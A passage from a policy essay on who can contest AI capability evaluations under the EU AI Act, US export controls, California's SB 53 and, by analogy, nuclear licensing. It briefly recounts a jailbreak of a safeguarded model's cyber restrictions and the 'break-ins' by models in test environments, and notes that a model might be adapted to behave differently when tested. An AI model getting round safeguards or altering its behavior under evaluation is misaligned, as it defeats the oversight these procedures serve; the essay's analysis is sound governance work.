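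These questions come close to addressing whether the tests are sound. A developer that has changed its risk assessment after an incident will have to explain what was wrong with the old one. But as of early December, the Commission does not appear to have announced an evaluation of its own or proceedings against any developer of a general-purpose model under the Act, so nobody has yet used the rest of the procedure.

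### When the Commission runs its own test

Article 92 lets the AI Office run its own evaluation of a model if the information it has gathered isn't enough to assess compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk. The Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. It can then appoint independent experts to do the testing.

Under the Regulation, the Commission can ask for access to the source code, the model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) and the computers that host it, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This access is at least as deep as the white-box access that Charnock and colleagues describe. It has to suit the aims of the evaluation, and the developer may not hamper the testing with technical restrictions.

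The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the testers' activity, as far as necessary to protect the evaluation. Uuk (2026) welcomed this rule in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, written for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. A developer that could watch the tests might adapt the model's behavior to them. CCIA Europe (2026), a trade association of technology companies, replied that developers need logs for security and to comply with other laws.

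Switching off the logs also makes it harder to challenge the test later. When Anthropic investigated its models' break-ins this summer, it found the faults in its test environments by searching transcripts. If the Commission's testers made a similar mistake, they might hold the only transcripts that would show it.

A developer can object to the experts who run the test. Under Article 92(2), they must meet the same criteria as members of the scientific panel: relevant expertise, independence from AI developers, and the ability to work diligently, accurately and objectively. A developer that thinks an appointed expert falls short may send the Commission reasoned observations. The Commission may end the appointment only if those observations "manifestly and unequivocally prove" that the expert doesn't meet the criteria, and even then it doesn't have to.

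A developer can sometimes challenge a method by objecting to the expert who chose it. It might argue, for example, that someone who has never run a long hacking evaluation lacks the expertise to choose a token budget for one. But if a well-qualified expert chooses a bad budget, the criteria for experts give the developer no basis for objecting to it.

The Regulation gives developers no formal opportunity to contest the test protocol before testing begins. The Commission must state the purpose and reasons for its access request and specify the technical conditions, but no provision requires it to disclose the tasks, the number of attempts or the passing mark, or to invite comments on them.

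A developer's lawyer could still try to use an older law to get a hearing before a model is tested. Mishcon de Reya's *Procedural Rights of Economic Operators of the General-Purpose AI Model* reproduces Article 94 of the AI Act, which gives model developers the rights that other companies have under EU product rules. *Procedural rights of economic operators* (2019) sets out those rights, which include at least ten working days to be heard before an authority takes a "measure, decision or order", unless the matter is urgent. The developer could argue that this covers a decision demanding access to its model. If that argument succeeded, the developer would be heard before the test, but it might still have to comment on a protocol it hadn't seen.

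At least part of the protocol should stay secret, because a developer that knew the tasks could train the model on them. This applies much less to the number of attempts, the token budget or the cutoff score. The Commission could disclose those in advance without revealing the tasks, which would bring out many methodological objections while they were still easy to fix. In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, for a January 2027 workshop on evaluators who work inside a developer for long periods, the AI Office asks how to resolve disputes about the scope of such an assessment, so it evidently doesn't regard the question as settled.

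### Keeping a model off the market

If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, Article 93 lets the Commission ask the developer to reduce the risk. The Commission can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Act calls these measures requests, but the Commission can fine a developer that refuses one. In a structured dialogue before any request, the developer may offer commitments. The Commission can make these binding and then declare that it has no further grounds to act. A dispute about whether one attempt was enough could therefore end with a commitment to add safeguards and no finding on the test.

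The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. To do this, it needs only a prima facie finding (one based on a first look at the evidence) that the developer has broken the Act, and an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest the Act protects.

Suppose the AI Office's first run of the 100 hacking tasks, with ten attempts each, gives a score of 59. That might be enough for an interim order, even if someone checking the transcripts later would find that the testers had misconfigured the environment. CCIA Europe objected that the Act doesn't give the Commission the power to issue such orders against models and that the draft Regulation gave developers no hearing. The final Regulation kept the power without adding a hearing. The older product rules require a hearing, but they let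 an authority act first in urgent cases and hold it afterwards, and interim measures are by definition urgent. Uuk wanted the Commission to be able to use the power also after proceedings had begun and against models already on the market.

Losing a release may matter more to a developer than paying a fine. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* quotes Edwin Weijdema, a technology executive, who expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year and to hurt more. Yet the Regulation's detailed rights of defense, including the right to see the Commission's file, are part of the procedure for fines. A developer facing a request to withdraw its model would have to rely on the ten-day hearing and general principles of EU law.

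### Fifty pages and 21 days

The procedure for fines begins when the Commission opens proceedings. If it finds no grounds for a fine, it closes the proceedings by a decision, but can reopen them later. Otherwise it sends the developer preliminary findings, its provisional statement of what the developer did wrong. At this point the developer can finally contest everything, from the choice of risk to the grading of individual tasks.

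The developer has to reply in writing, since the Regulation provides for no oral hearing where its experts could question the Commission's. The reply can be no longer than 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters on each. That allows roughly 35,000 words, which is plenty for one good objection, but a developer with twenty will have to choose among them. Annexes don't count towards the limit if they serve only as evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The results of a rerun could go in an annex, but the argument that the rerun was the right test would have to fit in the 50 pages.

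The Commission sets the deadline, which can be as short as 21 days, and doesn't have to consider anything that arrives late. Before the deadline passes, the developer can ask for more time, and the Commission will weigh the developer's reasons against the harm delay might do to the case. The March 2026 draft had allowed a deadline as short as 14 days, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). CCIA Europe had asked for at least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases.

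Whether 21 days is enough depends on the objection. The developer could easily rerun the hacking tasks in that time, but it could not replace a human comparison that it considers unfair. The developer may also be seeing the Commission's method for the first time.

The developer can't see the Commission's file until the preliminary findings arrive. The Regulation then gives the developer every document that the findings mention, with other people's business secrets removed. Outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, whom the developer has to name in advance, can normally see the whole file without redactions, but they may not share what they read with the developer. No one on the developer's side can see the internal documents of the Commission, the AI Board or the scientific panel, although the Commission may disclose what it needs to prove an infringement.

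Once the outside advisers get access, they have one week to ask the Commission to give the developer a redacted version of a further document, or to let more advisers see the file. The Commission will agree only in exceptional cases, when the access is indispensable to the developer's defense. A technical expert may need longer than a week to work out which of several thousand transcripts matter. The developer's own engineers could recognize a fault in the test most quickly, but they can't see the unredacted file.

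What a developer can contest will depend largely on what the Commission counts as an internal document, a term the Regulation doesn't define. If the testers' prompts, settings and transcripts go into the file, an outside expert can check how many attempts the model had and whether its environment worked. If the Commission treats them as internal, the developer will have to challenge a score without knowing how the testers produced it. The Regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, recognize a right of access to the file under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. They support putting at least the settings and transcripts in the file, because the developer can't answer a test result effectively without them.

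After the developer replies, the Commission decides whether to impose a fine, which can reach €15 million or 3% of the developer's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can impose one only if it finds that the developer infringed the Act intentionally or negligently. So where experts disagree about the right number of attempts, a developer that chose a low number for reasons it wrote down at the time can argue that it wasn't negligent. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

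The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, but each investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years plus any time spent in court. A developer would therefore be wise to keep its test records long after it stops offering the model.

### Who else can object?

Companies that build products on someone else's model ("downstream providers" in the Act) can complain to the Commission that the model's developer has broken its duties. They must give reasons and should attach evidence where they can. If a complaint leads to proceedings, the Commission must hear the complainant before closing the proceedings without a fine. A downstream provider might notice that a model is better at hacking than its published score suggests, but it depends on the developer for access and prices. Uuk warned that fear of retaliation would discourage complaints and asked for explicit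 protection of complainants' identities, which the final Regulation doesn't contain.

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a systemic risk, which is a recognized reason for the AI Office to run its own evaluation. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. Of all the outsiders, the panel is best placed to raise a methodological objection, because its members have the expertise and the AI Office already asks for their advice.

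Employees and contractors can use a whistleblower tool. Help Net Security reports that they can stay anonymous while answering follow-up questions through a secure inbox. Some faults may only be discovered this way. For example, a developer might run a test with ten attempts, dislike the result and publish the score from one attempt. An engineer at the company could know this, but no outside expert could learn it from the published report.

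The AI Office also has a complaints tool for the general public, but it doesn't cover complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. A biologist who reads a published evaluation and sees that the comparison group was badly chosen can't use it to report the flaw. She could write to a member of the panel, publish her criticism or persuade a downstream provider to complain, but she would depend on someone with formal standing to take it up.

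### The case for the limits, and the complaints about them

The Commission justifies the short written reply as a compromise between efficient proceedings and the right to be heard. Its concern for efficiency is understandable, because a large developer could produce objections faster than the AI Office's staff could read them. Soares quotes a Commission official who put that staff at 145, with 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The rules on confidential documents also protect downstream providers and others who give the Commission information.

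CCIA Europe and Uuk both commented on the March draft, from opposite sides, and each got some of what they wanted.

| Request | Made by | Regulation as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| A way for developers to object to an expert | CCIA Europe | Added, with a very high standard of proof |
| At least four weeks to reply | CCIA Europe | At least 21 days |
| Permission to exceed 50 pages in complex cases | CCIA Europe | Not added |
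| Declarations of interest from experts | Uuk | Added |
| Published summaries of the Commission's evaluations | Uuk | Not added |
| A way for researchers and civil society to submit evidence | Uuk | Not added |
| Evaluation periods long enough for the model's complexity and risk | Uuk | Not added |

The developers gained more time and a say about experts, but the main requests to open the process to the public failed. That leaves a serious gap when the Commission tests a model and finds no problem. It doesn't have to publish a summary in that case, so nobody outside can question whether it gave the model enough attempts. A well-funded developer will contest a weak test that overstates the danger but has no reason to complain about one that its model passed, so a weak test that understates the danger may go unchallenged.

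Uuk pointed out that EU competition law already lets interested third parties submit observations during proceedings. A similar rule for AI, with a page limit like the developer's, would give the Commission some more to read but would not require it to disclose anything secret. Efficiency alone seems a weak reason to have left such a rule out.

Uuk also thought the draft's test of experts' independence was weak. It covered contracts with developers over the previous 12 months, whereas the EU's medicines agency considers employment in the industry over the previous three years and its food safety agency considers a range of interests over the previous five. In the final text, the period is "at least" 12 months. Because stricter rules could leave the Commission with few people to appoint, Uuk proposed delaying them until August 2028.

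Other critics doubt that the Commission can check what developers tell it. In November, three AI policy organizations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent EU leaders an open letter. According to Uuk's summary, they argue that the Act's most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations. They ask the EU to use all its powers, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify evaluation results.

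### The hacking test in Brussels

The objector in the hacking example could make five complaints about the score of 38. Under the EU procedure, her chances depend on who she is and on what the AI Office would have to do to check each complaint.

Someone has to design a new test to address her complaint that the developer should have tested the model as an assistant to criminals. If she sits on the scientific panel, she can try to persuade her colleagues to issue an alert, and the AI Office can then build an evaluation around the assistant scenario. In a structured dialogue, the developer might persuade the AI Office to drop that scenario. If there is no dialogue, the developer will probably have to wait for the preliminary findings to argue that the scenario is unrealistic.

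The complaint about the single attempt is stronger against a developer that has signed the code. If the AI Office runs the test with ten attempts and gets 59, the developer can reply in one page that its cutoff was meant for single attempts and attach the dated document in which it chose the cutoff, if one exists. The developer will have more difficulty showing that the Commission's testers gave the model unrealistic tools, because it needs their settings to do so.

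The procedure is best suited to grading faults, like the one that rejected 14 correct solutions. The Commission can request the model's answers and regrade them without using the model. If the fault is in the Commission's own grader, an outside expert can list the mistakes in an annex, which doesn't count toward the 50-page limit. Both remedies depend on the answers being in the file.

If the Commission accepts the score but denies that it shows the model is safe, rerunning the evaluation will not settle the dispute. The Commission would have to show that the developer's reasons for treating any score below 50 as acceptable were inadequate, and that the developer was at least negligent in choosing that threshold. The Act gives no figure for acceptable risk. The Commission can raise this objection, but it would make a difficult first case.

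The easiest broken promise to prove is the failure to have an outside laboratory repeat the test. The AI Office may already know whether a developer did so, because the August requests asked about the use of outside evaluators. A signatory that had no outside evaluation would have to show that one of the code's exceptions applied. If it falsely told the Commission that a laboratory had repeated the test, an employee could report this anonymously. The developer could then be fined for the false answer even if its model was harmless.

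## What can be contested in the United States, and by whom?

The United States has no federal equivalent of the EU's AI Act, and no federal statute requires developers to evaluate their models for dangerous capabilities. An objector therefore can't argue in federal court that a test failed to meet a federal statutory requirement. The federal government asks developers for access to their models before release. In June 2026 it also used export controls, its rules on sending sensitive goods and technology abroad, to take two models off the market.

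A developer that disputes the government's finding has little chance of getting a judge to review the evidence. Outsiders must rely mostly on state law, which makes it much easier to challenge a broken promise or a false statement than a weak test.

### Voluntary access

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, 2026, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before releasing them to "trusted partners", early users that the developer and the government choose together.

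*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) says that this part of the order does not authorize mandatory licensing and that nobody can enforce the order in court. Most executive orders rule out enforcement in this way, but here no statute gives the developer separate rights.

Suppose the NSA tested the model in the hacking example with ten attempts per task and scored it at 59. Agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so the developer might never learn why its own score of 38 was lower. The order gives the developer no opportunity to object. It also covers only cyber capabilities, so it offers no way to question a biology evaluation.

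The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves the agencies to define "covered frontier model". They have not published a definition. The framework was due by August 1. A few days later, De Mooy (2026), a consultant on AI policy, reported in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the White House meant to keep the framework secret. It was still unpublished in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). De Mooy found no public rule on when the 30 days start, what can extend them or what a developer can do if it thinks the government is wrong.

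*License to Model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) asks how voluntary the review is. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), came close to answering at a House hearing in July. He said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they don't follow the order's procedure, according to S&P Global (2026). Kessler had already used one of these tools before the hearing.

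### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic's Fable 5 was a version of its Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to block cybersecurity tasks. Before its launch in June, the US government, the UK's AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that they found no universal jailbreak, meaning a technique that defeats the safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

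Then a researcher at Amazon found a narrower technique. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration. Kessler later declined to confirm Jassy's role and said the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, not on a phone call.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Under its terms, the company would need a license until further notice to give any foreign national access to either model, even inside the United States. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and explained how to apply for a license but gave no reason for the restriction, according to *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg, in News Times, 2026). Anthropic had no reliable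 way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) compares the two sides' very different accounts of the jailbreak. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar, said a trusted partner had shown that the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work. He said the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and imposed controls only when Anthropic refused. Anthropic said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It said the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find, and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

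In both accounts, someone got Fable 5 to find software flaws despite its safeguards. The accounts differ on what that proves, so this is a real case of the example's fourth complaint, with the developer as the objector. Anthropic accepted that the model had produced the results but denied that they showed unusual danger. A reviewer could check much of this in an afternoon by giving GPT-5.5 the same code. Anthropic says it confirmed that other models have the same ability. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* reports that a security researcher who reviewed the findings also thought ordinary defenders would ask the same questions. The government did not publish a comparison, so outsiders have more evidence for Anthropic's account, but most of it comes from Anthropic.

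On June 18, four House members from both parties asked Lutnick for the information a reviewer would need. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026) requests an explanation of the technical evaluations behind the decision, the names of the people or bodies that prepared them, and the criteria for lifting the order. The members also asked whether the Department had tested every model against the same standard, and offered to discuss the answers in a classified meeting if necessary.

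Kessler answered only some of this when he testified a month later. He said that no other department had reviewed the order and that none needed to. The State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licenses, but this order was an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a company privately that it now needs a license. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department.

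By then the models were available again. On June 26, Lutnick had let a list of trusted partners use Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases. The government lifted the controls on June 30 after Anthropic added safeguards, according to Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*, and Anthropic restored access on July 1. National Law Review adds that Mythos 5 remained limited to approved US institutions.

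The dispute therefore ended in a negotiated settlement, and no independent party decided whether the jailbreak was dangerous. The government's order, issued in response to one test, also interrupted another by cutting off AISI while it was evaluating the models.

### What a court could have reviewed

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). Under that law, a company can usually ask a court to set aside an agency's decision as arbitrary or unsupported by the evidence. Judges often defer to an agency on technical questions, but they expect it to explain its reasons.

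Export controls are an exception, because section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts work under the Export Control Reform Act from the APA's provisions on rulemaking, hearings and judicial review. The section has two exceptions, both concerning penalties. One entitles a company to a hearing before the Department can impose a civil penalty under the export rules. A developer could therefore get a formal hearing by defying the letter, but it would risk criminal prosecution.

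Section 4821 leaves the Freedom of Information Act in place, so anyone can request the government's evaluation. But the Act's exemptions for classified records and business secrets would probably cover most of the useful parts.

A company can still sue on the ground that an agency exceeded its legal powers (ultra vires review), but such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company challenged the Commerce Department's decision to put it on an export blacklist for using forced labor, which the company denied. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing. It said that to win, a challenger must show that the agency plainly violated a specific, clear and mandatory command in a statute.

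The court also said that this kind of review doesn't cover an agency's factual findings or the quality of its explanation. If Anthropic had sued on this ground, its argument that GPT-5.5 finds the same flaws would have been irrelevant. In the hacking example, a developer would lose even if it could prove that the government's grader had wrongly accepted 14 solutions. An objection to the number of attempts, the tools or the threshold would also fail.

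Arguments about the law have a better chance. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several weaknesses in the June letter. The regulation that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, but the order covered foreign nationals from every country. Users of Fable 5 also receive only its answers, not the model itself. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules, and using a model over the internet looks similar. The government might reply that a rival can train its own model on enough answers, so access gradually gives away the technology.

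Rozenshtein, a law professor, finds the government's position more plausible. Export-control rules define technology to include information needed to develop or use controlled items, so an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might qualify. But he doubts that this justifies blocking every answer to every foreigner. He also points out that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, apparently because members thought existing law didn't cover it.

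These arguments would be strong for a developer under ordinary review, but under ultra vires review the developer has to point to a clear prohibition, so uncertainty about the law favors the government. In the textile case, the court relied on a clause that lets the Commerce Secretary take any other necessary action that the law doesn't prohibit. It also doubted that a breach of the Department's own regulations could ever be enough for an ultra vires claim, which would weaken the complaint about military intelligence.

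The best ultra vires claim may be procedural. Lutnick's letter cited the Act's section on emerging technologies, and the House members asked whether he had followed that section's process of interagency review and public notice. Kessler has said there was no interagency review. If the statute required one here, omitting it would come much closer to violating a specific command than any mistake about the jailbreak would. Even then, a successful challenge might only oblige the Department to consult other agencies before reissuing the order.

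The government may also have a firmer legal basis in reserve. In January 2025 the Biden administration added the weights of advanced closed models to the list of controlled items. The Harvard essay treats that rule as rescinded, but National Law Review reports that BIS only announced a rescission and stopped enforcing the rule, and that the text is still in the regulations.

### Constitutional claims

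Section 4821 does not mention constitutional claims. The Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress has to be explicit if it wants to exclude them from judicial review, so courts can probably still hear them.

Anthropic has already challenged the Trump administration in court over another dispute, with some success. In February, the Defense Department labeled the company a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or to surveil Americans. Anthropic sued, arguing that the government was punishing it for its views on AI safety, according to OPB's *Anthropic sues the Trump administration over 'supply chain risk' label* (2026). A district court temporarily blocked parts of the government's action in March.

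Anthropic could have made a similar retaliation argument about the export order. Rozenshtein notes that the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict models with comparable abilities. But a retaliation case is about officials' motives, so a court could decide it either way without considering whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

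A developer could come closer to contesting the evidence by claiming that the government denied it due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure. In *Ralls v. CFIUS* (2014), the D.C. Circuit reviewed a presidential order that forced Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to give up wind farm projects on national security grounds. The court held that Ralls should have been shown the unclassified evidence and given a chance to rebut it. A developer might use that case to demand the government's test settings. The government would probably answer that Ralls lost property it had already bought, and that no one has a property right to export.

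A challenger who makes a free speech claim might obtain more than a review of the evidence. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, accepts that it is unclear whether a model's weights are speech, but argues that any system for licensing them should include First Amendment protections. The Supreme Court set out these protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. A censor may delay a film only briefly. It must itself go to court and bear the burden of proof, and the court must decide promptly.

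In 1999, a federal appeals court held in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* that export licensing of encryption code lacked the safeguards that *Freedman* requires. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, so it isn't binding. The argument is also harder to make for model weights, because people can't exchange ideas by reading and writing billions of numbers the way programmers do with source code.

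The June order had no end date and left Anthropic to apply for a license. Under the *Freedman* rules, if they applied, the Commerce Department would have had to go to court within days and prove its case, and Anthropic could have answered with its comparison to GPT-5.5. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes that Congress enact similar rules whether or not models are speech. The government would need an independently validated finding to keep a restriction in place, and the order would lapse if the government missed its deadlines.

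### The customer that sued

Anthropic didn't challenge the export order in court, but one of its customers did. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company, makes software for lawyers that depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians working in Canada. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23 and asked the judge to cancel the order, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

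Legion could point to a concrete injury, because it had paid for access and its staff could no longer work. It challenged the Department's powers, arguing that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and other laws, and that the models were "informational materials", which one of those laws protects from restriction. As a customer, Legion had seen neither the jailbreak nor the government's tests, so it would have struggled to contest the evidence even under a generous standard of review.

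Legion dropped the case once the models were back, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane. No judge ruled on its arguments. A restriction that lasts 19 days will often end before a court can decide whether it was lawful, and the developer has a strong reason to make a deal in the meantime. Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the license requirements again if circumstances changed, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*.

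### How much has to be secret?

The government has good reasons to keep some of this confidential. Publishing a jailbreak before the developer fixes it gives attackers instructions. The government's benchmark tasks need the same protection as the European Commission's, so that developers can't train on them. The government may also need to act quickly, since if a model really did make cyberweapons easy to use, a public consultation would give attackers weeks to use the model. Christakis, a law professor, wrote in *The Anthropic episode* that the order might reflect a legitimate concern about cybersecurity, but that it might also be misguided or disproportionate.

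Many of the critics, including De Mooy, agree that some technical details should be classified, but she wants the government to publish the standard it applies. For decades, export rules for encryption and computer hardware have set public thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping the methods of assessment secret. For a hacking test, the equivalents would be the number of attempts and the cutoff score.

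De Mooy also thinks a developer should get a written explanation, with redactions where necessary, and an appeal to another part of the government. She would let developers release models by default when the review period ends, unless the government invokes a specific legal power and explains why. That default would put pressure on the government to finish its tests, but it could also allow a dangerous model to be released because an agency was short of staff.

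Kessler told the House committee that he didn't think more regulation meant more national security. The committee's senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. In *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) had made the related criticism that the executive order itself relied on broad discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking.

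Secrecy about the jailbreak is hardest to justify toward the developer. Anthropic already had the model, and telling it exactly what the testers had done would not have helped any attacker. Its engineers needed those details to fix the fault or show that there was nothing unusual to fix.

### Broken promises under state law

None of the federal procedures lets outsiders argue that a model is more dangerous than its developer says. Under state law, outsiders can at least ask an attorney general to act.

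California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining, among other things, how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they use outside evaluators. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and its results. If a developer fails to publish these documents, breaks its own framework or makes a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, which can reach $1 million per violation.

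The Act doesn't say how good an evaluation has to be. A developer that promises one attempt per task, makes one attempt and reports the result accurately has complied, even if every expert thinks one is too few. The method becomes a legal problem only if the developer promised something better or misled people about what it did. If the developer had privately run the test with ten attempts and the model had scored 59, its public statement that the model scored below the threshold could well be misleading. If it never tried ten attempts, it could rely on the Act's exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

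This gives developers a reason to promise little. A commitment to "appropriate elicitation" is much harder to break than a commitment to ten attempts, although the specific one is more useful to everyone else.

New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach and is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The attorney general enforces it, and private citizens can't sue under it. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. The quality of the developer's evaluation could have been a central issue in a case brought under it.

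In February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework. OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity but, the group said, released it without all the safeguards the framework required at that level. OpenAI replied that the missing safeguards were necessary only if a model could also work autonomously over long periods, and that its tests showed no sign that this one could. No court appears to have ruled on the accusation.

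The Midas Project called this a broken promise, the kind of complaint that SB 53 is best suited to address. But OpenAI's reply depended partly on whether its tests were a good measure of long-term autonomy. An attorney general who took up such a case would have to challenge the tests to prove the breach, and could therefore raise a methodological objection under a law that doesn't mention method. This is possible only where the framework makes a duty depend on a test result.

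Employees can help an attorney general discover such problems. SB 53 protects staff who assess or manage serious risks if they report a violation or a substantial danger, and it lets them sue an employer that retaliates. An outsider who has read only the published summary can still write to the attorney general but can't make the state investigate.

### Nonprofits, the FTC and hired auditors

The nonprofit groups that sued five developers in November avoided this problem by relying on California's law against unfair business practices, which private plaintiffs can use if they have lost money or property. The California Supreme Court held in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023) that an organization can meet this test by diverting staff time to counter the practice it objects to. The nonprofits' claim that the AI threat took resources from their other work seems designed to fit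 that ruling.

Of the American routes, this one gives outsiders the most room to challenge an evaluation method directly. They could argue that releasing a model after testing it with a single attempt per task is unfair to the public, even if the developer kept every promise. They might also use a violation of SB 53 as evidence of an unlawful practice and ask for an injunction instead of a penalty. But the nonprofits want to stop the development of new models, and a judge may decide that only a legislature should do that, which could end the case without any discussion of evaluations.

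The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, has been investigating Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News said in October that the agency had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents and safeguards. The FTC has long held that a company needs a reasonable basis for factual claims about its products. If a developer told customers that tests had shown its model to be safe, the FTC could ask whether one attempt per task was a reasonable basis for that claim. The FTC would have a harder time acting against a developer that made no such claim. Members of the public can complain to the FTC but can't sue under the law it enforces.

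The newest proposal is for developers to hire their own reviewers. In September, Anthropic, OpenAI and four other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. They agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), and minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. An auditor could raise any objection its contract allows. Because the accord is voluntary, whether outsiders hear about those objections may depend on the companies.

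### Where each complaint could go

The table shows which of the five complaints about the score of 38 each route could deal with.

| Route | Who can use it | Complaints it could deal with |
|---|---|---|
| Talks under Executive Order 14409 | The developer | Any of the five, but with no right to see the government's test or get an answer |
| Suit claiming that an export order exceeds the Department's powers | The developer or an injured customer | None, because the court won't review the facts |
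| Due process or free speech suit against an export order | The developer, perhaps an injured customer | Any of the five, if the court requires the government to show or prove its evidence |
| SB 53 and, from January, the RAISE Act | The state's attorney general | The broken promise, and the others only where they reveal a false statement or a breach of the framework |
| California's unfair-practices law | State and local prosecutors, and private plaintiffs who have lost money or property | Possibly all five, though no court has yet decided |
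| FTC investigation | The FTC | Any flaw that leaves a public safety claim false or without a reasonable basis |
| Audits under the White House accord | Auditors the developer hires | Whatever the contract covers |

To contest the single attempt, the objector in the example should first check the developer's framework for a promise about elicitation. If there is one, she can report a breach to the attorney general. If not, she can compare the developer's advertising with its published results and report any discrepancy to the FTC. If the developer made no promise and did not advertise, she needs a plaintiff with money at stake and a judge willing to decide how many attempts are enough.

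The developer has the opposite problem if the government scores its model at 59. It may have the expertise and records to show that the test was wrong, but if the government responds to the score with an export order, the ordinary rules of review don't require any court to consider that evidence.

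## How does nuclear licensing keep objections to method out of hearings?

Neither the EU's AI Act nor US AI laws give the public a right to a hearing on a developer's tests. US nuclear law has given people a similar right for reactors since 1954. Anyone whose interests a new reactor may affect can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, for a hearing and argue there that the company's safety analysis is wrong. The NRC has spent decades working out which of these arguments to hear, and its rules are the most developed model for sorting technical objections.

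A company that wants to build a reactor submits a safety report and an environmental report, and the NRC's staff review them. An outsider who disagrees with either report files specific objections, called contentions. A licensing board, usually a lawyer and two technical experts, decides which contentions to admit and then holds a hearing on those. The company has the burden of proof at the hearing, so it has good reason to oppose contentions hardest at the admission stage.

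### Six requirements for a contention

The test for admission is in section 2.309(f)(1) of the NRC's procedural rules. eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability* has the text as of July 2026, and the NRC's November changes kept most of the test.

To have standing, the objector must show how the license could affect her property, finances or other interests. Living near the site is normally enough. The state where the reactor is located has standing automatically, but it still needs an admissible contention. The objector usually has at least 60 days to file after the official notice.

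Suppose an agency licensed AI models under the same rules, and the developer in the hacking example applied to release the model that solved 38 of 100 tasks. The objector who distrusts that result because the model had only one attempt at each task would have to meet six requirements.

The challenger must state a specific issue of law or fact, such as "One attempt per task understates what the model can do for an attacker who can try again." A claim that "the testing was inadequate" is too vague.

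She must briefly explain the basis for her claim, in this case how easily a hacker can repeat a failed attack.

An objection must raise an issue within the scope of the proceeding, which covers one application. A board would reject even a well-made argument that nobody should build frontier AI models.

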